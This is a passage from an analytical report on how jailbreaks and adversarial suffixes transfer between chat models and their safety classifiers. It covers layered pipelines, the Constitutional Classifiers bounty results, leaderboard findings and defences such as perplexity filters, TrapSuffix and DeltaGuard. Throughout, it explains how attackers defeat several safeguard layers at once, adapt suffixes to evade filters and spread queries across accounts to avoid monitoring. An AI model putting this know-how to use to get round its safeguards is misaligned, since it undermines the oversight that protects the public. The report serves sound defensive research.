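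A system that uses both kinds of safeguard is therefore difficult to attack with a suffix optimised only on the chat model. The content classifier can flag the request, and the jailbreak detector can flag the suffix.

### What an output classifier receives

A safeguard that checks only the chat model's answer never receives the suffix unless the answer repeats it. In *PRP*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) measured how well ordinary suffixes work against this setup. They used large chat models as guards and asked each one whether an answer contained harmful content. The suffixes came from smaller Vicuna and Guanaco models.

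| Chat model | No guard | Llama 2 70B as guard | Vicuna 33B as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 33B | 90% | 16% | 14% |
| Guanaco 13B | 88% | 21% | 14% |

The two guards let through 16% to 24% of the answers that the suffixes had obtained. To see whether the suffixes also made those answers harder to detect, we can compare them with harmful answers that didn't require a suffix. Mangaokar and colleagues also tested three chat models that would answer most harmful requests without an attack, and the same guards let through 8% to 22% of those answers. The ranges overlap so much that there's little sign of any transfer to the guards.

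Specialised safeguards don't always do better than chat models at this task. Without any attack on the guard, Llama Guard let through about half of the answers from each of the three models, while Llama 2 and Vicuna let through less than a quarter. Mangaokar and colleagues gave Llama Guard only the answers, and it may need the request to recognise some answers as harmful. They also counted any answer without a known refusal phrase as a success, so some answers that Llama Guard let through may have been harmless.

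### From one safeguard to another

Mangaokar and colleagues' PRP attack is the best-known early example of transfer between safeguards. It succeeded 80% of the time against Llama 2 70B guarded by GPT-3.5, without being optimised on either model. The jailbreak prompts it started from had succeeded 66% of the time on unguarded Llama 2, and never when GPT-3.5 was guarding it.

The 80% isn't an evasion rate for GPT-3.5, because the attack also made Llama 2 itself more likely to answer. The tests with the three more compliant chat models come closer to isolating the guard:

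| Guard | Success without PRP | Success with PRP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8% to 17% | 53% to 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% to 19% | 80% to 85% |
| Gemini Pro | 4% to 13% | 59% to 67% |

None of these guards was used to optimise the attack, so this is transfer in the strict sense, and the increases are large. But all three are general chat models prompted to judge harm, and all are several generations old. Mangaokar and colleagues tested Llama Guard only with attacks that had access to it. The attack could also have transferred unusually well to GPT-3.5 because some of the models used to create it were versions of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The result shows that private guards can be vulnerable to attacks developed on other models, but it doesn't give a transfer rate for the specialised safeguards that companies use today.

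The evidence for transfer to a more recent commercial detector is weaker. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) found that information from an open detector made most attacks on a closed one, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, somewhat more successful. The paper tested only this pair. On 78 jailbreaks, no attack gained more than three successes, which could easily be chance. The gains were larger on 476 prompt injections, at up to about 10 percentage points. The attacks also used the closed detector's responses, so they still required access to it.

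### Do related models share weaknesses?

Developers often build a safeguard by fine-tuning a chat model they already have. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, and Zizzo and colleagues note that Granite Guardian 3.0 is a fine-tuned version of IBM's Granite 3.0 chat model. Such a safeguard might have the same weaknesses as the chat model it came from, which would be a problem if a company used it to protect that model. If this shared-ancestry hypothesis is correct, a suffix optimised on a chat model will transfer better to a safeguard built from that model than to an equally good safeguard with a different origin.

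Experiments on chat models make such transfer plausible. Chang and colleagues found that models derived from the same pretrained model were vulnerable to almost the same jailbreaks, and Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model. A model can also keep behaving like the one it was derived from after it is trained as a classifier. *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that Aegis Guard, a safeguard fine-tuned from Llama Guard, behaves much like Llama Guard. However, this observation describes only a few outputs, and both models are safeguards.

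Turning a chat model into a safeguard changes its task much more than fine-tuning it into another chat model does. Whether the safeguard inherits the chat model's weakness to a suffix probably depends on what the suffix does inside the model. Suppose a chat model represents a request with two numbers, 5 for harmfulness and 4 for the tendency to refuse, and a suffix lowers the refusal number to 1, so the model answers. A related safeguard that bases its verdict on the harmfulness number would still label the request unsafe. If the suffix instead lowered the harmfulness number to 1, the safeguard might make the same mistake as the chat model.

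Some evidence suggests that a safeguard model may still detect jailbreaks that work on a chat model with the same ancestor. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks could suppress refusal without erasing the model's representation of harm, and a safeguard might even benefit from inheriting that representation. But a jailbreak that leaves the representation intact in one model may not do so in another, and a suffix optimised against the chat model might alter the representation as well as suppress refusal.

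Mangaokar and colleagues tested an extreme case of shared ancestry, in which the same model writes the answer and checks it. They used prompts that a language model had rewritten to be persuasive. The table shows the share of answers that each guard let through, calculated from their success rates.

| Model that wrote the answer | Llama 2 70B as guard | Vicuna 33B as guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 67% |
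| Vicuna 33B | 73% | 59% |
| Guanaco 13B | 60% | 39% |

As a guard, Llama 2 let through more answers than Vicuna did, whichever model had written them. If models were more likely to let through their own answers, this gap should be large on Llama 2's answers and small on Vicuna's. It was 18 percentage points on Llama 2's answers, 14 on Vicuna's and 20 on Guanaco's. The difference between 18 and 14 fits this prediction but could easily be chance, and the gap was largest on Guanaco's answers, which neither guard had written.

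This is some evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis, but it concerns answers rather than suffixes, because the guards received only the text that the attack had produced, without the prompt. All three models also come from Meta's Llama line, so even the "unrelated" combinations share some ancestry.

### Correlated misses

Another way to look for shared weaknesses is to check whether safeguards miss the same prompts. If two safeguards receive the same prompt and miss harmful prompts at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both miss it is

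$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20% and the misses are independent, both will miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.6, both will miss 4% + 0.6 × 16% = 13.6%, more than three times as many.

Two safeguards can have highly correlated misses without sharing a common ancestor. Suppose two unrelated safeguards each miss 60 of 100 subtle requests and none of 100 obvious ones. If their misses among the subtle requests are independent, they will both miss 36 of the 200 requests, or 18%. Each misses 30% overall, so if their misses were independent across all 200 requests, they would both miss only 9%. The correlation is about 0.43, and it comes entirely from some requests being harder to classify than others.

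Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate these explanations. They attacked Vicuna-7B behind each of seven defences, using JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, and calculated how strongly the successes against each pair of defences correlated. They also repeated the attack on Vicuna with no defence, and separate runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.620. A correlation between two safeguards is therefore evidence of a shared weakness only if it is clearly higher than 0.620.

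None of the 21 pairs met that standard. Five had correlations above the baseline, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates that made up the baseline differed from each other by up to 0.094. Among the pairs that didn't include the safeguard model, adjusting for how easily each request worked on undefended Vicuna removed 71% of the association, so the difficulty of the requests seems to explain much of the overlap.

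The experiment provides little evidence about shared ancestry because only one of the seven defences was a safeguard model. The others included filters, a system prompt and two probes, so there was no pair of related classifiers to compare. The attack was also optimised separately for each defence, so two defences could fail on the same request but on different prompts. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, such a result doesn't show whether one prompt would defeat both.

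The probes read the chat model's activations, so they are even more closely tied to it than a fine-tuned safeguard is. One probe was good at separating ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the attack prompts, which it scored in the same range as harmless text. However, the attacker knew about the probe, so this result doesn't show that a suffix optimised on the chat model alone would have defeated it.

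Language models also make correlated errors in medicine. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions and found that when strong models failed, they tended to fail together and with high confidence. This is a reason to check whether safeguards do the same, but the study did not test models on classifying prompts that an attacker had altered.

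### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a safeguard related to the chat model with a similar one that isn't. Doing so would take two unrelated chat models, A and B, and a safeguard fine-tuned from each. Both safeguards would need the same training data and instructions, and thresholds that gave them the same false positive rate. The researchers would optimise suffixes on each chat model alone and try all of them on both safeguards. The results might look like this:

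| Evasion rate (invented figures) | Safeguard made from A | Safeguard made from B |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes optimised on A | 30% | 12% |
| Suffixes optimised on B | 14% | 26% |

The average is 28% for the related pairs and 13% for the unrelated ones, a difference of 15 percentage points. This difference can't be explained by A producing stronger suffixes or by the safeguard made from A being weaker, because each set of suffixes and each safeguard appears once in a related pair and once in an unrelated one. Testing only the first column would not have ruled out the first explanation, and testing only the first row would not have ruled out the second.

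The researchers would also need to test the requests with no suffix and with random tokens, since Kim and colleagues' results show that a weakness to unfamiliar text can easily be mistaken for transfer. Several pairs of models would be better than one, because two chat models can differ in many ways besides their ancestry. Building safeguards from both the pretrained models and the finished chat models would show whether any shared weakness comes from pretraining or safety training.

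The researchers could use the same models to gather the missing evidence on transfer from safeguards to chat models. They could optimise suffixes on each safeguard, add them to harmful requests, and test whether the chat models comply more often, and whether compliance rises most in the chat model related to that safeguard. gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard would be a natural pair to start with, as would Granite and Granite Guardian, because the weights of all four are public.

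## What happens when a model and its classifiers must be defeated together?

To get a harmful answer out of a safeguard pipeline, an attack has to defeat every layer on the same attempt. How hard this is depends on how good each layer is and on whether the layers fail on the same inputs.

### From 0.2% to 10%

Suppose a company attacks each layer of its pipeline separately, using the same 1,000 harmful requests. The input filter misses 10% of them. The chat model, with no filters around it, complies with 20%. The company then gives the output filter a harmful answer to every request, and the filter misses 10% of those. If a failure in one layer makes a failure in the others no more or less likely, the end-to-end ASR is

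$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.002$$

or two requests in 1,000. But if the requests that pass the input filter are also ones that the model answers and the output filter misses, 100 get through, which is 10%.

| How the failures overlap | Pass the input filter | Also get a harmful answer | Also pass the output filter | End-to-end ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer tends to catch what the others miss | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
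| Independent | 100 | 20 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Partly shared | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2% |
| Fully shared | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Each layer's failure rate is the same in all four rows. If failures are fully shared, the company could remove the output filter and the chat model's safety training without changing the result. The top row is also realistic, because a suffix that suppresses a chat model's refusals can make a jailbreak detector more likely to flag the prompt.

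Where a system falls in this range depends largely on how well attacks transfer between layers. If suffixes optimised on the chat model also fool both filters, the result will be close to 10%. Even without transfer, the layers will miss some of the same requests, because subtle requests are hard for every layer. An attacker can also optimise against several layers at once, as PRP did with a chat model and its output guard. Multiplying published miss rates to estimate a pipeline's strength therefore assumes that the layers fail independently, which an attacker will try to prevent.

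### A research pipeline and its repairs

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a research pipeline that had an input classifier and an output classifier. They succeeded on 71% of requests with black-box access and on 33% with an attack developed on a stand-in. An earlier attack succeeded on 0%, so a test that used only that attack would have missed the pipeline's weakness.

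The 33% result involved some contact with the target, because the researchers saved time by trying attacks on its individual components and picking the most promising ones. They also allowed 40 attempts per request. On the other hand, they set the classifiers to flag 15% of harmless prompts, which is far too strict for most products, so a usable pipeline might have stopped fewer attacks. The layers gave some protection, since even the 71% was below the earlier attack's success rate on the chat model alone.

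McKenzie and colleagues mainly recommend hiding which layer blocked a prompt. A pipeline that reveals this lets an attacker work on one layer at a time, like a thief opening a combination lock whose dials click at the right digit. If the lock has three dials of ten digits, the clicks reduce the maximum number of tries from 1,000 to 30. To hide the layer, a company can make all refusals look alike, for example by having the chat model write the refusal when a classifier has flagged the prompt. It can also run every layer even after one has flagged the prompt, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one did.

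These measures do little against an attack prepared on another system. To defend against such attacks, McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to control access to their safeguard models, and to avoid releasing close relatives of them as open weights or as a separate moderation service. They also expect a safeguard to resist transferred attacks better if its developer fine-tuned it on private data or started from an unpublished pretrained model. This advice depends on related models sharing weaknesses, which is plausible for safeguards but has little direct evidence. Keeping a safeguard's weights private also makes it much harder for outside researchers to test.

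McKenzie and colleagues gave their output classifiers the whole answer at once. They expect their transferred attack to fail against a classifier that checks the answer as the chat model writes it, which is how Anthropic's classifiers work.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounty programme in which people spent about 3,700 hours attacking one version for rewards of up to $15,000. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, but the programme produced only one fully universal jailbreak. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also looked for weaknesses in several versions before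 deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The first published system to offer this protection increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say these drawbacks limited its use in practice, and most of their work on the successor went into reducing them.

Their exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, initially increased compute by half. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3, running the large one on 100 exchanges takes 300 units. Screening all 100 with the small one and sending the 10 most suspicious to the large one takes 100 + 30 = 130 units. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag only leads to a second check.

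The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the chat model's activations. This first check adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier.

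The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
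| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final design clearly uses less compute than the original. Its refusal rate is also far below the original 0.38%, though slightly higher than that of the two designs before it. Anthropic measured the final rate by running the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

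The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four designs were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur 4% to 5% of the time.

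The later attackers also probably had an advantage, because for the last two designs Anthropic paid more for broad jailbreaks and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. Even so, no participant in those tests found a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme only measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, so it can miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped attacker would find.

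New classifiers can also interfere with legitimate work. F5 (2026), a security vendor, reports that Anthropic added a classifier in mid-2026 for prompts that seek software vulnerabilities or code to exploit them. Anthropic built the classifier in response to a jailbreak, which it blocks in more than 99% of tests. It also flags some legitimate requests, and all flagged prompts go to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

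### Do the layers miss the same exchanges?

McKenzie and colleagues chose second classifiers that read only the model's output, because a prompt that fools an input classifier might also fool any later classifier that reads it. Anthropic let its second classifier read the prompt too, accepting that risk in return for the extra context.

Suppose an input classifier misses 10% of attacks. If it is paired with an output-only classifier that misses 20% of harmful answers, whatever the prompt, 2% of attacks pass both. Suppose it is instead paired with an exchange classifier that misses only 5% of all attacks, but 40% of those that fool the input classifier. Then 4% pass both, even though the exchange classifier by itself misses a quarter as many attacks as the output-only one. The exchange classifier would be the better choice if it missed fewer than 20% of the attacks that fool the input classifier.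 Anthropic's red-teaming results favour the exchange classifier, although the counts are small.

The probe can take context into account while overlapping less with an external classifier, because it depends on the chat model's weights and the external classifier has its own. Cunningham and colleagues compared these classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and a small external classifier's was lower than that between two external classifiers' scores, even though all of them had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers.

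The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which probably makes the results look a little better than they should, though equal weights did almost as well. A more important limitation is that nobody had adapted those exchanges to the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe, for example, failed against an attacker who knew about it. The live red-teaming of the production system is better evidence, because the attackers could keep adjusting to its responses.

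For traffic that reaches the second stage, the production system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a weighted total above 0, and an exchange scores 3 on the probe and 2 on the classifier. The total is (0.55 × 3) + (0.45 × 2) = 2.55. An attacker who lowers only the classifier's score must bring it below about −3.7, much lower than the score at which the classifier alone would classify the exchange as harmless. An attack that transfers only weakly between the probe and the classifier may therefore fail.

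This protection applies only to exchanges that the probe flags, because the classifier never checks those that score too low. Using two stages therefore saves money more than it adds a barrier, and the probe has to be sensitive enough to miss very little. Anthropic's probe sends about 110 exchanges to the classifier for every one that the system finally refuses.

### Attacks that need many queries

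In February 2026, researchers at UK AISI reported that they had automated an attack on the classifiers guarding two deployed systems. The attack took hundreds of thousands of queries and triggered many flags, which would normally have led to bans, but the researchers' accounts were exempt. They automated only the attack on the classifiers and used an existing jailbreak to overcome the chat models' refusals. They concluded that defenders need to monitor patterns across many queries as well as judge each one.

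To see what monitoring can add, suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of ordinary queries and the company reviews any account with at least five flags in 1,000 queries. An ordinary user would average half a flag per 1,000 queries and, if flags occurred at random, would have about a 2 in 10,000 chance of reaching five. An attacker whose queries were flagged 10% of the time would reach five after about 50 queries. At that rate, a search of 660,000 queries would draw 66,000 flags, and the attacker would need more than 16,000 accounts to keep each one below five.

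Real flags aren't random. A virologist might trigger the classifier every week, so the company would need people to review the accounts the rule picks out. The rule also can't detect an attacker's search on a downloaded model. If the resulting jailbreak transfers, the company receives only the finished attack and perhaps a few failed attempts. Monitoring therefore makes direct black-box attacks much harder but gives less protection against transferred ones.

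### How useful are the answers?

An attacker who gets past every layer might still get a poor answer. Some jailbreaks disguise the request or the response so heavily that the model has trouble with the task, and researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax". Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other.

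Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. It measured the loss as a share of normal accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. The same jailbreak could therefore score higher for capability gain in the Jailbreak Rating Framework each time a stronger model appears.

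Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more.

GCG suffixes had almost no effect on accuracy, even on the weaker models, probably because they leave the request readable. But a content classifier can read it too, so an attacker who has to defeat both the model and the classifier might seem to have to choose between an attack that the classifier recognises and one that makes the answer less accurate.

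Zhu and colleagues found that most jailbreaks, but not all, either fail to get past the classifier or make the model less accurate. Using 25 harmful biology prompts, they measured how often each of 28 jailbreaks got past Anthropic's deployed classifier. Most almost never did. Some elaborate encodings got through more than half the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. UK AISI's automated attack got nearly every prompt through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making its answers worse.

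All the authors work at Anthropic and tested only Claude models. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect substitute for the long, practical tasks that worry safety researchers most. In a preliminary test on one agentic task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. This loss may have disappeared sooner for answering questions than for carrying out projects.

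### The same techniques on four deployed systems

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares complete deployed systems. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques in general form, because companies often patch the exact prompts that circulate online, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. In July 2026, FAR.AI reported the results for four companies' leading models.

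| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. FAR.AI's launch page, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $58 as the price of an attack that worked on Grok in every field. But the full report requires success in only one field, and the attacks from the random search tended to work in only one.

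These results cover jailbreak techniques but not adversarial suffixes. Timm and colleagues excluded all methods that search repeatedly for a string that works, such as GCG. A ready-made suffix from an open model would need no search against the target, but they left universal suffixes for later work because finding one takes a lot of computation. A model's leaderboard rank therefore doesn't measure how well it resists transferred suffixes.

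All four models received the same 1,500 attacks, so the results show how well fixed attacks transfer between systems. None of the 448 attacks that were universal on Grok was universal on Claude or GPT. The overlap between Grok and Gemini was large. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 (385 + 231 − 500) were universal on both, though not necessarily in the same field. At least half of the expert attacks that were universal on Gemini were therefore also universal on Grok.

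A zero in the table doesn't mean that no harmful request succeeded. Each attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a field before the researchers tested it further, so an attack that worked on three was out. The automatic judge was also strict. In a sample of 600 answers labelled by hand, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other answers. If those error rates applied to every attack, one would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%:

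$$\frac{0.75 - 0.023}{0.764 - 0.023} \approx 0.98$$

The judge may make fewer mistakes on the strongest attacks, but the counts for all four models are probably too low. This undercounting is unlikely to explain the gap between the models.

The zeros are also compatible with a small share of the untried combinations being universal jailbreaks. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the 95% interval for the true share extends to about 0.4%, which would be about 400,000 if there were 100 million combinations, and the techniques can form more than that. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers spread their sample evenly over the main techniques instead of drawing from all combinations equally. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his UK AISI team's work with most of the leading developers, that the team jailbroke every frontier system it tested, although the effort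 required had risen considerably.

Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. The test also found no universal jailbreaks for the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which fits that explanation. But the researchers could observe only the output of each complete system, so they couldn't tell whether a classifier had stopped an attack or the chat model would have refused anyway. To find out, a developer would have to run the same 1,500 attacks with each layer switched off in turn. The developer could then also measure how much the layers' failures overlap, a measurement that no developer in these studies has published for a deployed system.

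## Which defences make transferred attacks fail?

Someone who transfers an attack develops it on another system and can't revise it against the target's defences. Evaluating a defence therefore requires testing it with both attacks that weren't adapted to it and attacks optimised against it. A defence can also block or degrade legitimate use, and a company has to weigh that loss against the results of both tests.

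### Filtering improbable text

A gibberish suffix puts tokens side by side that people almost never write together. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is and blocks prompts that score too high. Boreiko and colleagues built one from simple counts. In a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, they counted how often each token directly follows each other token. The probability of a pair is its count divided by the count of its first token. They add 1 to every pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of eight tokens in a row, *w*₁ to *w*₈, averages over the seven pairs:

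$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Suppose "hot" appears 1,000 times in the collection, followed 100 times by "water" and once by "gravel". Ignoring the added 1, "hot water" contributes a factor of 10 and "hot gravel" a factor of 1,000. A text containing one of each pair would have a perplexity of √(10 × 1,000) = 100. The filter blocks a prompt if the perplexity of any eight-token stretch exceeds 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

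The table gives average success rates on ten chat models. The template attack combines a hand-written template with random search, and PAIR uses a language model to reword the request.

| Attack | No filter | Filter added afterwards | Attack adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Template attack | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

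(The paper prints 9% for GCG with the filter added, but the ten results behind that average come to about 1%.)

The researchers made the attacks in the middle column on the same chat model without the filter. A gibberish suffix from a different model would be about as improbable as these, so the filter should stop most transferred suffixes of this kind. It does little against readable attacks.

The filter reduces an attack's success only modestly if the attacker knows about it. On Llama 2, the adapted template attack lowered the typical perplexity of its suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold. It still succeeded on 63% of requests, compared with 82% before. A stricter filter, set to reject 5% of ordinary text, was more effective, and the same attack struggled to exceed 25% on Llama 2. The adapted prompts also worked on GPT models, so making a suffix more probable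 doesn't stop it from transferring.

A filter with a more elaborate score gave no extra protection. In a test with 50 requests to Llama 2, the adapted template attack succeeded 62% of the time against both the counting filter and a filter that used Llama 2's own probabilities. Attacking the second filter took about 4.5 times as much computation, but Boreiko and colleagues think this extra computation gives a false sense of security. All the prompts adapted to a version that scores short stretches also passed one that scores the whole prompt. The researchers also adapted the attack to Llama Guard 2, but published the result only as a curve, without exact numbers.

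Scoring the whole prompt can also miss gibberish, because the readable text around it lowers the overall perplexity. For example, a prompt with 180 ordinary tokens at a perplexity of 20 and 20 suffix tokens at a perplexity of a million has an overall perplexity of only about 59. This may explain why a perplexity filter had no effect on the template attack in *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The attack succeeded on 94% of requests to Qwen 2.5 with or without the filter.

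Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejects requests far more often in some languages than in others. It rejected 0.3% of HarmBench requests in English, but 29.0% of the same requests in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, so a company with customers in Finland couldn't use it as it stands. The researchers connect these differences to how complicated a language's word forms are, but that doesn't fit Russian, where the filter rejected only 1.0%. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. Rates may be low in these three languages because the tokeniser splits non-Latin scripts into very small pieces, whose combinations recur often.

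### Setting traps for the optimiser

Du and colleagues' own defence, TrapSuffix, leaves the prompt alone and changes the chat model so that suffix searches go wrong. (They have since retitled the paper *Snare*.) It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to some of them:

$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$$

If **W** has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the setting Du and colleagues used, **B** has only 8 columns and **A** only 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as **W**. The whole addition takes about 16 MB of memory.

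The developer first picks 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text. Training then compares random suffixes with copies that have a trap token swapped in. It rewards the model when the swap lowers the attacker's loss and when the gradient ranks the trap token as the best replacement, so that a search drifts towards it. It also keeps the loss for trapped suffixes high enough that they seldom work. Finally, it teaches the model to answer trapped suffixes with harmless text that doesn't sound like a refusal, because some attacks, including AutoDAN, stop searching as soon as refusals disappear. Every success that AutoDAN reported on the defended Qwen and Llama 3 models was false, as were 96% of those on Vicuna, though an attacker with a better test for success would have kept searching.

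Du and colleagues ran five attacks on three models with 100 requests each, and report that TrapSuffix cut the average success rate from 53% to 1%. (The abstract gives the final rate as "below 0.01%", but the 0.01 in the table is a fraction, which is 1%.) However, they count a jailbreak as a failure if its suffix contains a trap token, since the company could trace it. If every harmful answer is counted as a success, 124 of the 1,500 attempts succeeded, or 8%. Of these, 91 came from Yang and colleagues' attack, which was designed to transfer well and still worked on about 30% of requests.

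If a company blocked prompts that contain trap tokens instead of just tracing them, it might block many legitimate ones. A single trap token is enough to mark a prompt, and the rule for setting that threshold guarantees only that about 80% of ordinary prompts contain none.

In TrapSuffix, the researchers used Yang and colleagues' attack to optimise suffixes on three original models. The suffixes worked well on those models but never on the versions adapted with TrapSuffix. This is striking because closely related models usually share jailbreaks. However, the researchers compared only the original and TrapSuffix versions, so an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same size would be a useful control.

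Du and colleagues also describe transfer from the adapted models to the originals as near zero, although some suffixes kept limited effectiveness. This result is harder to interpret because a suffix that fails on its own source model has little effect to transfer. The defence also does not reliably protect other companies' models. With Llama 3 as the source, adding TrapSuffix lowered average transfer to four other open models from 20.8% to 8.0%, but with Qwen as the source, average transfer rose from 10.0% to 14.5%.

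In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew the trap tokens and avoided them, and in one version could also take up to 4,000 search steps. No attack succeeded. But these tests used only GCG on Qwen, where GCG had succeeded on 28% of requests without a defence, compared with 89% for Yang and colleagues' attack and 94% for the template attack. The test of whether knowing the trap tokens helped the attacker used only 25 requests, so its zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%. An adaptive version of one of the stronger attacks would be a much better test.

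Ordinary users might notice a small loss of quality. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.7 points on Llama 3, 1.5 on Qwen and 4.2 on Vicuna. Changes on a science reasoning test ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on Qwen to a gain of 17.4 on Vicuna.

### Detecting attacks from activations

A successful suffix moves a model's activations away from the refusal direction, but harmless prompts also produce activations far from it. A detector that measures the activations only once may therefore confuse attacks with harmless prompts. DeltaGuard, which Adiletta and colleagues proposed after their joint attack on chat models and Prompt Guard 2, tracks how this measurement changes from token to token.

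DeltaGuard computes the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at a few positions just before and after the answer begins. It then finds the three labelled examples with the most similar sequences and takes their labels as votes. For example, a harmless prompt might give the sequence 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.05, a known attack 0.15, 0.14, 0.05, 0.04, and a new prompt 0.13, 0.15, 0.06, 0.04. The new prompt's last value fits either example, but its whole sequence is about five times closer to the attack (a distance of 0.02, against 0.13). In Adiletta and colleagues' experiments, the jointly optimised suffixes showed a similar pattern, with somewhat higher similarity before the answer and a noticeable drop once it began.

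The table shows the average probability of being benign that each detector gave to requests for malicious code, across five chat models.

| Prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | DeltaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 76% | 0% to 3% |
| With a suffix optimised on the chat model | 29% to 52% | 0% to 4% |
| With a suffix optimised on both models | 93% to 96% | 0% to 7% |

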